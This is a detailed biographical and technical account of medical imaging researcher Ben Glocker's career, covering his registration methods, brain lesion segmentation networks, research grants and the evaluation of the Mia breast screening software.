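# Ben Glocker: career and research from TU Munich to Imperial College London

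## Who is Ben Glocker, and how did the career start in Munich and Cambridge?

Ben Glocker is a computer scientist who develops and tests software that reads medical scans. He is Professor in Machine Learning for Imaging at Imperial College London, where he co-leads the Biomedical Image Analysis Group (BioMedIA), according to his staff page, *Professor Ben Glocker*. His current research is mostly about whether such software is safe to use on patients.

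The field is called medical image computing. A CT or MRI scan is a grid of voxels, which are 3D pixels that each hold a brightness value. Registration means computing the spatial transformation that aligns matching structures in two images, such as brain scans taken a year apart. Segmentation means marking which pixels or voxels belong to a given organ or lesion, so that a doctor can measure a tumour or plan radiotherapy around it. Disease detection means judging directly from the image whether disease is present, for example whether a mammogram shows signs of cancer. These tasks overlap. If an expert has outlined the organs in one scan, registering that scan to a new patient's scan transfers the outlines, so nobody has to redraw them.

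### Munich and Paris

Ben Glocker finished a diploma in medical computer science at the Technical University of Munich (TU Munich) in November 2006. A month later he started doctoral work there in Nassir Navab's group, Computer Aided Medical Procedures. His research began with a diploma thesis on image registration that allows tissue to deform, and the thesis won the Werner von Siemens Excellence Award in 2007. The speaker biography for *Random Fields for Image Registration*, a talk he gave at Microsoft during his doctorate, mentions several months at École Centrale Paris, while his CV at Imperial College London lists him as both a research assistant in Munich and a visiting researcher in Paris for the whole of 2006 to 2010.

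Nikos Paragios hosted Glocker in Paris. Nikos Komodakis and Georgios Tziritas, from the University of Crete, also collaborated, and Komodakis contributed the solver on which the approach depends. Glocker presented the first version in July 2007 at the Information Processing in Medical Imaging conference in Kerkrade, the Netherlands. His presentation won the François Erbsmann Prize for the best talk by a first-time presenter, according to his old TU München staff page, *Ben Glocker*.

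### Registration with a finite list of moves

To fit one person's brain scan to another's, each small region needs its own displacement, because shifting and rotating the whole scan is not enough. Glocker's 2010 tutorial, *Random Fields for Image Registration*, uses the example of a volume 256 voxels on a side, which has 16.7 million voxels that can each move in three dimensions.

The usual approach at the time was gradient descent, which computes the derivative of a score for how badly the images match and adjusts the deformation until the score stops falling. This can give very precise results, but the search may get stuck in a poor local minimum. It also ties the software to one measure of the match, since a new measure needs a new derivative. That is a nuisance in medicine, where the two images may come from different kinds of scanner and the same tissue can be bright in one and dark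 in the other.

Glocker instead assigned each part of the image one move from a short list. *Dense Image Registration through MRFs and Efficient Linear Programming* (Glocker, Komodakis and colleagues, 2008), published in *Medical Image Analysis*, describes the full method.

The method starts by laying a coarse grid of control points over the image. It estimates displacements only for these points and smoothly interpolates them for the voxels in between, which cuts the number of unknowns from millions to hundreds or thousands.

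Each label in the finite set stands for one displacement, such as "4 mm to the left". With the default settings, a 3D problem has 1,331 labels if moves in every direction are allowed, or 31 if moves are restricted to the three main axes. The team normally used the 31.

Every assignment of labels to control points then has an energy, and lower is better:

E(l) = Σ_p V_p(l_p) + Σ_p Σ_q∈N(p) V_pq(l_p, l_q)

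Here l_p is the label at control point p, and N(p) is the set of its neighbours on the grid. V_p measures how badly the images match around p after p moves. V_pq penalises disagreement between neighbours, and in its simplest version is a weight times the length of the difference between their two displacements. Without this penalty, points in a blank or noisy region would scatter. A model with many linked variables, each depending directly only on its neighbours, is a Markov random field.

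In a toy example of the trade-off, two neighbouring points, A and B, can each move by −1, 0 or +1. The mismatches for those moves are (5, 1, 4) for A and (6, 3, 1) for B, and the smoothness penalty is w times the difference between the two movements, counted once for the pair. A matches best at 0 and B at +1, which gives a mismatch of 2 and a total of 2 + w. Keeping both at 0 gives a total of 4, and moving both to +1 gives 5, with no penalty in either case. With w = 1, (0, +1) is best, with a total of 3. With w = 3, its total rises to 5, so (0, 0) is best at 4. When w is above 2, the smoothness penalty outweighs the better match at B.

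With two points you can try all nine combinations. The coarsest grid in the brain experiment described below had 7 × 7 × 6 points, which with 31 labels gives more than 10 to the power 438 combinations. Instead of trying them all, the solver, Fast-PD, rewrites the problem with variables that are 1 if a point takes a given label and 0 if it does not. Dropping the requirement that these be whole numbers leaves a linear program, which minimises a linear cost under linear constraints. Every linear program has a companion problem, the dual, and any valid solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the minimum energy. Fast-PD improves the labelling and the bound in turn until the labelling's energy is close to the bound. The final energy is provably at most 2·d_max/d_min times the true minimum, where d_max and d_min are the largest and smallest penalties for a pair of different labels. Glocker and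 colleagues found that in practice the gap between the energy and the bound closes almost completely.

The method needs no derivatives because the solver uses only a table of mismatch values, which can be computed in any way, and a set of non-negative penalties. To fill the table, the software shifts the whole source image by one displacement, measures the mismatch around every control point at once, then repeats this for the next displacement. This shortcut assumes that the area around each point moves as one block, which is only roughly true.

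Repeating the process corrects much of that error. After each round, the software warps the image, resets the grid and shrinks the moves, by default to a third of their previous size. A short list of moves can therefore still produce an alignment finer than one voxel. Capping each move at 0.4 times the grid spacing also guarantees that the tissue never folds over itself.

For the brain experiment, the team used eight MRI scans in which experts had marked the grey and white matter. They registered one scan, the template, to each of the other seven, carried its markings across, and compared them with the experts' markings on those seven scans. They measured agreement with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap of two regions divided by their combined size, so 1 is perfect agreement. The main competitor was a gradient-descent method by Daniel Rueckert and others, whose software came from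 the Imperial department that Glocker later joined.

| Method | Grey matter (Dice) | White matter (Dice) | Time per registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine only (shift, rotate, scale, shear) | 0.705 | 0.643 | 4 minutes |
| Rueckert's method, gradient descent | 0.815 | 0.755 | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Glocker and colleagues | 0.847 | 0.814 | 8 minutes |

The test used only eight brains and one template, and the size of the speed-up depends on the method used for comparison. The team also ran Elastix, another gradient-based package, on one set of synthetic 2D images. The new method took 10 seconds and Elastix took 118 when both scored the match by squared brightness differences. With mutual information, a statistical measure for images from different scanners, the times were 45 and 71 seconds, and the gradient-based methods were sometimes slightly more accurate. Still, cutting a registration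 from nearly four hours to eight minutes makes it far easier to run a study on hundreds of scans.

In publications from the Munich years, the group applied the framework to stitching partial MRI scans into a whole-body image, segmenting knee cartilage, tracking needles, and estimating motion between video frames (optical flow). Siemens Medical Solutions funded part of the 2008 work. Two US patent applications came out of this period, one with Paragios and Komodakis on the registration method and one with Navab and others on combining images from an MRI scanner.

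Glocker's doctoral thesis, *Random Fields for Image Registration* (Glocker, 2011), has the same title as the talk and the tutorial. According to its front matter, he submitted it on 9 September 2010, three weeks before starting at Microsoft, and the faculty accepted it on 16 May 2011. Navab and Paragios were the examiners. TU München's announcement, *Dissertation Defense of Ben Glocker*, dates the defence "Monday, June 9, 2011". However, 9 June was a Thursday and 9 May was a Monday, so the defence probably took place on 9 May, a week before the acceptance.

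The method is now outdated for registering scans. Since the late 2010s, many groups have trained neural networks on large numbers of image pairs. These networks output the whole deformation in one pass, without a new search for each patient.

### Microsoft Research Cambridge

Glocker was a postdoctoral researcher in Microsoft's Machine Learning and Perception group in Cambridge from 1 October 2010 to 30 September 2013. He was also a research fellow of Darwin College, University of Cambridge, from 2010 to 2012. Within weeks of arriving, he gave the college's science group a talk on what computer science can do for everyday clinical work.

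In Munich a person had designed the energy and a solver minimised it, whereas the Cambridge group trained its software on examples labelled by experts, mostly with random forests. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests, such as "is this voxel brighter than that one?", which ends in a prediction. A random forest combines the predictions of many such trees, each trained with some randomness, so that their mistakes partly cancel. *Classification Forests for Semantic Segmentation of Brain Lesions in Multi-Channel MRI*, a chapter Glocker wrote with Geremia, Zikic and others, explains that forests appeal in medicine because they handle several tissue types at once, cope with thousands of measurements per voxel, and generalise well even when training data are scarce, as medical data usually were.

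The clearest success came in October 2012, when an entry by Darko Zikic, Glocker and others won BraTS, a challenge on brain tumour segmentation. It was hosted in Nice by MICCAI, the main international society and annual conference for medical image computing. The organisers set up the challenge because research groups had been testing their methods on different private scans, which made the published results hard to compare. Menze, Jakab and colleagues (2012), in *MICCAI 2012 Challenge on Multimodal Brain Tumor Segmentation*, accepted twelve submissions, and each team then had to process unseen scans on the spot.

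Their forest classified every point in the brain as tumour, oedema (the swelling around a tumour) or background. Diseased and healthy tissue can look equally bright at a single point, so Zikic and Glocker's team had the trees compare each point with others up to 20 mm away, and also gave them a rough first estimate of the tissue type. The forest had 40 trees, each up to 20 levels deep, and took one to two minutes to segment each patient's images.

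Before the contest, the team tested its method on each patient in turn, leaving that patient out of the training data. For 20 real patients with high-grade tumours, the mean Dice score was 0.71 for tumour and 0.70 for oedema. For 10 patients with low-grade tumours, it was 0.62 for tumour and 0.44 for oedema. These scores were modest for a winning entry, and the low-grade outlines were not accurate enough for surgeons to rely on.

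Deep neural networks, which learn from the raw images which patterns to look for, soon overtook forests here. To draft outlines for the 2021 edition, the organisers combined three earlier top performers, DeepMedic, DeepScan and nnU-Net, according to *Advancing Precision*, a 2025 review of the challenge's data. All three are deep networks, and DeepMedic came from Glocker's later group at Imperial. The 2023 winner reached a Dice score of 0.91 for the whole tumour, according to the comparison in *OMT and tensor SVD–based deep learning model for segmentation*. The data, labels and scoring all changed between 2012 and 2023, so the older and newer scores are not directly comparable, but there was clearly progress.

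### Finding the right neighbours

The neighbourhood approximation forest is probably the most interesting idea from the Cambridge work. A simple way to analyse a new scan is to find the most similar scans in a database and copy what is known about them. The difficulty is deciding which scans count as similar. For estimating a patient's age from a brain scan, the most useful matches would be scans of people of the same age, but the patient's age is unknown. Scans can be matched by appearance instead, but the matches are often people of a different age.

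Konukoglu, Glocker and colleagues (2013), in *Neighbourhood Approximation using Randomized Forests*, got around this by using the desired similarity only during training. The user supplies a distance between every pair of training scans, here the difference in age. At each branch of a tree, the algorithm tries many brightness tests and keeps the one that produces the two most compact groups, measured by the average distance over all pairs in a group. Suppose four scans of people aged 30, 32, 70 and 72 reach a branch. The average age gap is 20.5 years, counting each scan's zero distance to itself. A test that separates the two younger people from the two older ones reduces the average to 1 year within each group, so the algorithm would keep that test over one that mixes the ages.

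A new scan then passes down every tree using only brightness tests, so the patient's age isn't needed. In each tree, it ends up in a final group of training scans. The algorithm counts how many trees put each training scan in the same group as the new one, and the training scans with the highest counts are the estimated neighbours.

On 414 brain MRIs, predicting each person's age from the 15 nearest neighbours gave a typical error (root mean square) of about 8.5 years, compared with about 12 when neighbours were chosen by overall appearance. The trees had selected regions known to change with age, such as the fluid-filled ventricles and the area around the hippocampus. Two other trained methods did about as well. Konukoglu and colleagues cite one with errors of 8 to 9 years on a slightly smaller set of the same scans, and in their own comparison linear discriminant analysis, a classical technique,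 did slightly better at its best setting.

They also tested the method on segmentation, using 70 unaligned CT scans of different parts of the body. Two small blocks of a scan counted as similar if experts had labelled their voxels alike, regardless of appearance. The method's average Dice score over twelve structures was 0.86, compared with 0.83 for retrieval by appearance and 0.77 for an ordinary forest that classified voxels one at a time, though the ordinary forest did better on the lungs. The team acknowledged a practical drawback, which is that the software needs the database of labelled blocks whenever it runs. The article by Konukoglu and colleagues won the Medical Image Analysis–MICCAI Best Paper Award in 2013.

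Segmenting those CT scans required no registration, even though registration was the subject of Glocker's thesis. Another method from the same years reduced the need for it. Copying outlines from many expert-labelled scans normally means registering each scan to the new patient, which is slow. In *Atlas Encoding by Randomized Forests for Efficient Label Propagation*, Zikic, Glocker and Criminisi instead trained one small forest per labelled scan and used a single averaged atlas as the common reference.

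### Locating a camera in a room

Some of Glocker's work in Cambridge was not medical. *Scene Coordinate Regression Forests for Camera Relocalization in RGB-D Images* (Shotton, Glocker and colleagues, 2013) is about estimating a camera's position and orientation from a single frame that records both colour and depth. A robot needs this when it has lost track of its location, and a headset needs it to place virtual objects in a real room.

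They trained a forest on one room to predict, for any pixel, which 3D point in the room it shows. Perfect predictions at three pixels would be enough to determine the camera's position. Real predictions are noisy, so the software makes many guesses at the position from random triples of pixels, checks them against further pixels, discards the worse half, refines the rest and repeats until one guess is left.

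The team recorded seven scenes with a handheld Kinect, Microsoft's depth-sensing camera, and counted an answer as correct only if it was within 5 cm and 5 degrees of the camera's true position and orientation. The forest clearly beat both competing methods by that standard in all but one scene. Later researchers still predicted room coordinates but replaced the forest with neural networks. Glocker's CV lists two US patent applications from this line of work, with Jamie Shotton, Andrew Fitzgibbon and others at Microsoft, and a later one with Andrew Davison and others on modelling three-dimensional spaces.

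In 2013 ERCIM, a European consortium of research institutes in informatics and mathematics, gave Glocker an honorary mention in its Cor Baayen Award for promising young researchers. Julien Mairal of the French institute Inria won the award. Glocker's Microsoft post ended that September, and he started as a lecturer at Imperial the next day.

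## What did Glocker build at Imperial, and with whom?

Imperial College London lists four posts for Glocker in its Department of Computing: Lecturer from October 2013, Senior Lecturer from September 2017, Reader (the rank below professor) from September 2019, and Professor in Machine Learning for Imaging from September 2022.

Daniel Rueckert founded BioMedIA, the group Glocker joined. Rueckert's registration software had been the main comparison in Glocker's 2008 brain experiment. Rueckert came to Imperial as a lecturer in 1999 and headed the department from 2016 to 2020, according to *Daniel Rueckert* (2024), a biography from the International Academy of Medical and Biological Engineering (IAMBE). Since 2020 he has also held a chair at TU Munich.

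BioMedIA already had large projects when Glocker arrived. A BioMedIA news page from those years, *iFIND project launched*, announces a £10 million award from the Wellcome Trust and the UK's engineering research council, and a six-year project to map how nerve connections develop in babies' brains before and after birth. In his March 2016 talk *Machine Learning for Medical Image Analysis*, Glocker listed the group's members as three academics (Rueckert, Bernhard Kainz and himself), 14 PhD students, and 14 postdocs and research associates. BioMedIA now has five academics, including two additions who were on the 2016 list, Wenjia Bai as a postdoc and Chen Qin as a PhD student.

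Glocker's own grants from 2014 to 2016 covered spinal surgery, whole-body cancer scans, dementia and head injuries, according to Imperial College London's *Grants*. The head injury work led to the group's best-known software.

### From random forests to a deep network

In 2015 Glocker and a colleague, Lopez-Andrade, used random forests to win a challenge on segmenting the discs of the spine. That year Glocker also won ISLES, a challenge on segmenting stroke lesions, with a deep neural network that was mainly the work of Konstantinos Kamnitsas, a PhD student.

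In *Efficient Multi-Scale 3D CNN with fully connected CRF for Accurate Brain Lesion Segmentation* (2016), Kamnitsas, Ledig and colleagues tested the network, DeepMedic, on scans of head injuries, tumours and strokes. The head-injury scans came from Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge, and David Menon, Virginia Newcombe and others at the University of Cambridge worked on the study. The lesions in these scans ranged from large bruises to tiny scattered spots, and their brightness overlapped heavily with that of healthy tissue. A forest can use only measurements that researchers have designed for it, such as the average brightness of a box some distance away. Kamnitsas and colleagues concluded from recent challenges and their own attempts that relying on such measurements was too limiting.

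A convolutional neural network learns its measurements. Its basic part is a filter, here a 3 × 3 × 3 block of weights. The software slides the filter over the scan, and at each position it multiplies the brightness values by the weights, adds the products and applies a simple non-linear function. This produces a map with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The next layer applies filters to those maps, so later layers respond to more complicated patterns. Training adjusts all the weights to make the network's output match the experts' outlines.

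One layer covers a cube 3 voxels wide, and each further layer adds 2 voxels to the width, so eight layers cover 17. With 1 mm voxels, the network would have to classify each point from a cube 17 mm wide, which is too small to show where in the brain the point lies. Larger filters would cover a wider region, but in 3D the number of weights grows quickly with filter width. A single 5 × 5 × 5 filter has 125 weights, while two successive 3 × 3 × 3 filters cover the same width with 54.

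DeepMedic gets round this with two parallel paths of eight layers each. The first works on the scan at full resolution and picks up fine detail. The second works on a region centred on the same point in a copy of the scan shrunk by a factor of three, so its eight layers cover a cube 51 mm wide. The software then enlarges the second path's maps to match the first's and stacks the two sets. Two more layers combine them, and an eleventh gives every voxel a probability for each class, such as lesion or healthy tissue.

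In the brain tumour data, 92% of voxels were healthy, so a network could be right most of the time without ever finding a tumour. The team therefore trained on small blocks of the scans and centred half of them on diseased tissue, which cut the healthy share to 59%. Each block was 25 voxels wide, and the network made predictions for the central 9 × 9 × 9 voxels in one pass. This provided 729 training examples per block with far less computation than processing 729 separate patches.

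### Cleaning up the result

The network sometimes leaves stray specks or holes, so a final stage tidies the labels. It uses a conditional random field, a close relative of the Markov random field in Glocker's thesis, and again looks for the labelling with the lowest energy:

E(z) = Σ_i −log P(z_i) + Σ_i Σ_j≠i [z_i ≠ z_j] · k(i, j)

Here z_i is the label of voxel i and P(z_i) is the probability the network gave that label. The bracket is 1 if two voxels have different labels and 0 otherwise. The penalty k is largest for voxels that are close together and similar in brightness. The model links every pair of voxels, not only neighbours. That would normally be far too slow to compute, but k is built from Gaussian (bell-shaped) functions, so the software can approximate all the pairwise terms at once with a kind of blurring.

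Suppose the network gives a voxel a 60% chance of being lesion. Each label's penalty is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, which is 0.51 for "lesion" and 0.92 for "healthy". If all the similar voxels around it are labelled healthy, and the total penalty for disagreeing with them is more than 0.41, "healthy" has the lower total penalty and the speck disappears.

For comparison, the team trained a random forest much like the one that won BraTS in 2012. They tested everything on 61 head-injury patients by cross-validation, in which each patient's scan is segmented by a model that did not see it in training. The Dice scores were:

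| Method | Without clean-up | With clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.511 | 0.548 |
| DeepMedic | 0.623 | 0.630 |
| Average of three DeepMedic networks | 0.642 | 0.645 |

Most of the improvement came from the network. The clean-up stage helped the forest more because the forest's output had more errors to fix. In a separate test on 15 of the patients, adding the second path raised the score from 0.649 to 0.666. A single-path network with as many weights as DeepMedic reached only 0.652, which suggests that the second path's wider view mattered more than the extra size, though the differences are small for 15 patients. One patient had a blocked blood vessel, a kind of damage found nowhere else in the data, and the networks failed to mark it.

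### ISLES 2015 and scans from other hospitals

Entrants in ISLES 2015 received MRI scans of 28 stroke patients, with the lesions outlined by experts, and were tested on scans of 36 other patients. DeepMedic, which combined the average of three networks with the clean-up stage, came first of 14 entries with a mean Dice score of 0.59. The next two scored 0.55 and 0.47, and the lead over second place was not statistically significant. The winning software was still clearly worse than a person, since two experts who outlined the same lesions agreed with each other at 0.70.

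All the training scans came from one hospital, but eight of the test scans came from a second, and every entry did worse on those eight. Kamnitsas and Glocker's team saw a similar drop on the BraTS 2015 tumour data. DeepMedic with clean-up scored 0.898 for the whole tumour in cross-validation on the training scans, but 0.847 on the 110 test scans. The organisers confirmed that some test scans came from centres that had supplied no training data. Kamnitsas and colleagues blamed differences in scanners and settings and called the problem a major bottleneck for large studies. Much of Glocker's later research is about this kind of problem, called dataset shift, in which the data a model is used on differ from the data it was developed or tested on.

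The lesion work earned an honourable mention in NVIDIA's Global Impact Award in 2016. The team published its code, and a grant in 2019–20 paid for turning DeepMedic into an easy-to-use tool for clinical researchers. By April 2026 the article by Kamnitsas and colleagues had 3,011 citations on Scopus, a database of academic literature.

### Why the 2017 entry mixed its models

For BraTS 2017, the group combined several networks instead of trying to build a better single one. In *Ensembles of Multiple Models and Architectures for Robust Brain Tumour Segmentation*, Kamnitsas, Bai and colleagues (2017) observed that a network's mistakes depend heavily on its designers' choices, such as the number of layers, how they rescale brightness, and which score they train the network to improve. For example, networks trained directly on overlap scores such as Dice tended to give very confident predictions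 even when they were wrong. Designers usually pick the settings that do best on the scans they have, which may not be the best settings for other scans.

Averaging several networks cancels mistakes that only some of them make. Researchers already commonly averaged copies of one network trained from different random starting points, but such copies share a design and so make many of the same mistakes. The group combined two versions of DeepMedic with three fully convolutional networks (FCNs) and two U-Nets. A U-Net shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. MRI brightness has no fixed scale, and early tests did not show which of three ways of standardising it was best, so the team trained each of the seven networks once with each method, for a total of 21 networks.

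The combined model, EMMA, averages their probabilities:

P(class | scan) = (1/21) Σ_m P_m(class | scan)

Each voxel gets the class with the highest average probability across the networks. If three networks put the chance of tumour at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the average is 0.6, so the voxel is labelled as tumour. Averaging doesn't correct a mistake that all three networks make.

The organisers supplied 285 labelled cases for training and 46 cases for validation. They kept the validation outlines hidden, but teams could score themselves against them repeatedly online. For the final test, each team had 48 hours to process 146 new cases and could submit once. EMMA won against more than 50 teams. Its Dice scores are below, alongside those of UCL-TIG, one of the two teams that finished just behind it. The enhancing tumour is the part that brightens after an injection of contrast dye. The core also includes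 dead and other solid tumour tissue, and the whole tumour includes the core and the swelling.

| Entry and data | Whole tumour | Core | Enhancing tumour | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA, validation | 0.901 | 0.797 | 0.738 | 2 |
| UCL-TIG, validation | 0.905 | 0.838 | 0.786 | 21 |
| EMMA, test | 0.886 | 0.785 | 0.729 | 1 |

UCL-TIG led on all three regions in validation, after 21 attempts, but lost the final test. That fits the group's argument about tuning to the scans at hand. However, Kamnitsas and colleagues did not have the other teams' test scores, so they could not say how far their rivals' scores had dropped. They also did not report scores for the 21 networks separately, so it is hard to tell how much of the win came from mixing designs and how much from averaging many networks.

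DeepMedic and EMMA have since been superseded. Most groups today start from a U-Net, often nnU-Net, which configures itself for each new dataset. Combining different designs is still common, and *How we won BraTS 2023 Adult Glioma challenge?* (2024) describes an entry that combined convolutional networks with transformers, a newer type of network, and trained them on additional synthetic tumour scans. Stroke challenges now also test more strictly for dataset shift. ISLES 2022 has 400 cases, and all its test scans come from a hospital that supplied no training scans, according to *Automated Multi-Modal MRI Segmentation of Stroke Lesions and Corticospinal Tract Integrity*.

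### MIRA, the European grant

In 2017 Glocker won a European Research Council Starting Grant, which funds early-career researchers for about five years. It supported a project called MIRA, short for "Next Generation Machine Intelligence for Medical Image Representation and Analysis". The European Union contributed €1,499,292, according to a copy of the official project data on the site Opendata, web and dolomites. MIRA began on 1 February 2018 and ended on 31 January 2024, a year later than first planned.

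The proposal's summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, opens by describing machines that read scans with "super-human performance". Most software at the time learned one task on one organ. Glocker proposed to train on many tasks and organs together, using very large collections of scans from the general population, so that what a model learned from one task would help with the others. He also wanted to link the scans to age, lifestyle, genetics and disease. A model that has learned what is normal for a given kind of person can flag what is not. For example, brain ventricles of a certain size might be normal at 80 but suspicious at 40.

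Glocker already planned to address trust when the grant was announced. He told Imperial College London at the time that current methods "behave more like black boxes" and that researchers needed to know when those methods work and when they get it wrong.

The final report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, counts more than 50 papers. Several of the results it singles out concern that second aim:

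- **Predicting failures.** The team developed ways to estimate how well a model has done on a new scan when no expert has outlined it. In one of them, reverse classification accuracy, the software treats its new outline as if it were correct and uses it to segment older scans that experts have already outlined. If the results are poor on all of them, the new outline is probably wrong.
- **Stress testing.** The team put image classifiers through a set of tests designed to expose their weak points before anyone relies on them.
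- **BLAST-CT.** This tool finds and outlines different types of bleeding in CT scans of injured brains, to help doctors decide on treatment in emergency and intensive care. The team tested it on data from several centres.
- **Causal image generation.** The team built models that can produce counterfactual images, meaning versions of a real scan that show how it might have looked had one factor been different.

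The report also says that learning several tasks together made segmentation more accurate and efficient, which was a goal of the proposal. This is the project's own account, though, and the public summary gives no accuracy figures. The stated objective no longer includes super-human performance and is now to support experts with robust and reliable measurements. That seems a sensible change, given how much trouble a second hospital had caused in 2015.

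### Prizes and service to the field

NeuroNet, described in an early MIRA paper, is a single network that reproduces the output of several existing brain-segmentation programs. The paper won the Philips Impact Award at the 2018 conference on Medical Imaging with Deep Learning (MIDL). BioMedIA as a whole won the Imperial President's Award for Outstanding Research Team in 2019.

Imperial College London's *Brief Bio* of Glocker also lists three prizes from workshops at MICCAI. In 2021, he and his co-authors won best paper at one workshop for a way to recognise scans unlike those a model was trained on, and were runners-up at another for work on segmentation. In 2022, they won best paper at a third for automatic analysis of brain injuries.

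Glocker sat on the editorial board of *Medical Image Analysis* from 2015 to 2024. He chaired MIDL in 2019 and co-organised Medical Imaging meets NeurIPS, a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, from 2017 to 2020. The World Economic Forum chose him for its Young Scientists Community for researchers under 40, and he served on the steering committee for the community's code of ethics.

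## What has Glocker done for companies and public bodies?

Glocker's longest-running company role began at Kheiron Medical Technologies, the London developer of Mia, software that checks screening mammograms for cancer. Peter Kecskemethy and Tobias Rijken founded Kheiron in 2016. They met Glocker that year at a deep learning summit where he was speaking, wanted his opinion of what they were building, and eventually asked him to become an adviser, according to Kheiron's *Dr. Ben Glocker, One of the World's Top Researchers in Machine Learning* (2021).

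In November 2021, while on sabbatical from Imperial, he joined Kheiron's staff as Head of Machine Learning Research. He said that academia is a great place for new ideas, but "we sometimes struggle to move these ideas beyond the writing of scientific papers". He argued that researchers also need to build clinically useful products to improve patient care. Part of his job was to help ensure that Kheiron's algorithms worked for patients of all ethnic backgrounds, wherever they lived, which is the dataset shift problem in a commercial setting. Kheiron said he had been an associate professor for the previous eight years, but he had held three different ranks at Imperial in that time.

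DeepHealth, a subsidiary of the large American medical imaging provider RadNet, bought Kheiron in October 2024. DeepHealth already had its own breast cancer software. Its chief operating and technology officer, Sham Sokka, said the purchase would speed up the introduction of its breast cancer products in Europe (Axente, 2024, *Deephealth Expands Its AI-Powered Cancer Diagnostic and Screening Portfolio*). According to DeepHealth, Mia received its CE mark, which European law requires for medical devices, in 2019.

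An older biography from Imperial College London still gives Glocker's Kheiron title, but his current staff profile does not. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, discloses that he is "a part-time employee of DeepHealth" but gives no job title. The paper also credits the research chair at Imperial that Kheiron co-sponsors, so his university research and company work are financially linked.

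### How Mia fits into double reading

The NHS invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. Two people read each mammogram independently and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests, such as further mammograms, ultrasound or a biopsy. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want a recall. This takes a lot of staff time, and the UK has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*.

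Mia combines several convolutional neural networks. It analyses four X-ray images, two of each breast, and gives the case a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a chosen threshold, Mia recommends a recall. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but causes more false alarms.

A screening centre can use that recommendation in several ways:

- As a full second reader, Mia replaces the second person whenever it agrees with the first reader, whether they both favour a recall or both favour clearing the woman.
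- As a negatives-only second reader, Mia replaces the second person only when it and the first reader both favour clearing the woman.
- As an extra reader, Mia replaces nobody. Two people read every mammogram as usual, and senior readers then look again at any that Mia flagged but the usual process cleared.

When Mia is the second reader and its result differs from the first reader's, a second person reads the mammogram as usual. Either form of second reading saves work, though a person still reads every mammogram at least once. Mia and the first reader could both miss a cancer that a second person would have caught. Extra reading adds work, with the aim of finding more cancers.

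### What the screening committee asked for

Glocker used to be a member of the AI task group of the UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers in the four UK countries on whether to adopt changes like these. The committee first looked at AI in 2018, when it had to consider what evidence it would need about software that classifies mammograms. It set up the group because a later proposal to use AI in diabetic eye screening raised questions that required more expertise, according to the committee's *Safety first approach to AI in screening* (2021). Steve Halligan chaired the group, and its members included clinicians, computer scientists, screening experts and specialists in assessing medical tests.

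The UK National Screening Committee commissioned a review of AI in breast screening, which found that people were still better than the software at spotting possible cancers (*More work to do before we know if AI is safe*, 2021). The review concluded that the evidence was too limited in quality and quantity to recommend AI for the job.

The task group then set out what evidence would be needed. Glocker and 12 others co-wrote the resulting article, *UK National Screening Committee's approach to reviewing evidence on artificial intelligence* (Taylor-Phillips, Seedat and colleagues, 2022). They wrote that knowing what share of cancers the software detects is not enough, because some cancers would never have harmed the woman, and finding those leads to needless treatment and worry. The committee therefore also wants to know what kinds of cancer the software finds and what happens to interval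 cancers, those found between screening appointments.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also explained why studies of old mammograms can mislead. Normally only the women readers recalled went on to have a biopsy, so if the software flags a woman the readers cleared, there may be no test result to show which was right. In laboratory tests, radiologists read differently because they know that no patient depends on the answer. The group concluded that the committee needed prospective studies, which follow women through screening while the software is in use. They thought large retrospective studies were still useful for comparing results between groups of women.

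Glocker's government advisory role overlapped with his job at Kheiron, where he had been Head of Machine Learning Research for almost seven months when the article appeared in June 2022. Both roles were public, since Kheiron mentioned the advisory work when it hired him and Imperial College London listed the two together. The article's advice was also demanding for companies like Kheiron. Glocker co-authored a retrospective study of Mia by Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2021), which lists two affiliations for him, one shared with Kheiron's founders.

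### ARIES: 306,839 past mammograms

ARIES, a larger retrospective study that Glocker co-authored, tested whether Mia would work equally safely for different groups of women. Oberije, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, ran the software on 306,839 screening cases from 2017 to 2021. The cases came from 236,739 women at centres in north London, Devon and Gateshead, none of which had supplied data to train Mia. The team fixed the software version and thresholds in advance, then worked out what would have happened if Mia had been a full or a negatives-only second reader.

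These are the cancers found per 1,000 cases:

| Group | Two human readers | Mia as full second reader | Mia as negatives-only second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8.1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Under 60 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| 60 and over | 10.2 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Less dense breasts | 7.6 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Dense breasts | 8.9 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| White | 9.9 | 9.6 | 9.7 |
| Non-White | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

Mia would have cut the human reading workload by 42.5% as a full second reader and by 39.6% as a negatives-only reader. The share of women recalled fell from 4.4% to 4.1% in either role. Among recalled women, the share who had cancer rose from 18.6% to 19.5% with the full second reader and to 20.0% with the negatives-only reader.

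Detection was slightly lower in every group. The overall loss was about 12 cancers per 100,000 cases with the full second reader and 11 with the other. Oberije and colleagues tested for "non-inferiority", which means they set the largest loss they would tolerate beforehand and then checked that the true loss was unlikely to exceed it. They allowed a relative fall of 5%, or about 40 cancers per 100,000 cases, and every group passed. The design was also unlikely to show a gain, because it could not confirm new cancers in women who had never been recalled.

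Human readers' results already differed between groups. Of the women they recalled, 19.6% of White women had cancer, compared with 17.5% of non-White women. Some differences are biological, since cancer is more common at older ages and dense tissue can hide a tumour. The study therefore tested whether Mia widened the gaps, and found that it did not widen them by much. Detection fell most for White women, by 0.24 per 1,000 with the full second reader.

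The evidence on ethnicity is the weakest. Only the London centre recorded ethnicity, and the information was missing there for about one case in six. The main comparison also put Asian, Black, mixed and other women into one group, so a problem affecting only one of these groups could have gone unnoticed. The breast density data came from another DeepHealth AI tool, because UK screening centres do not routinely record density.

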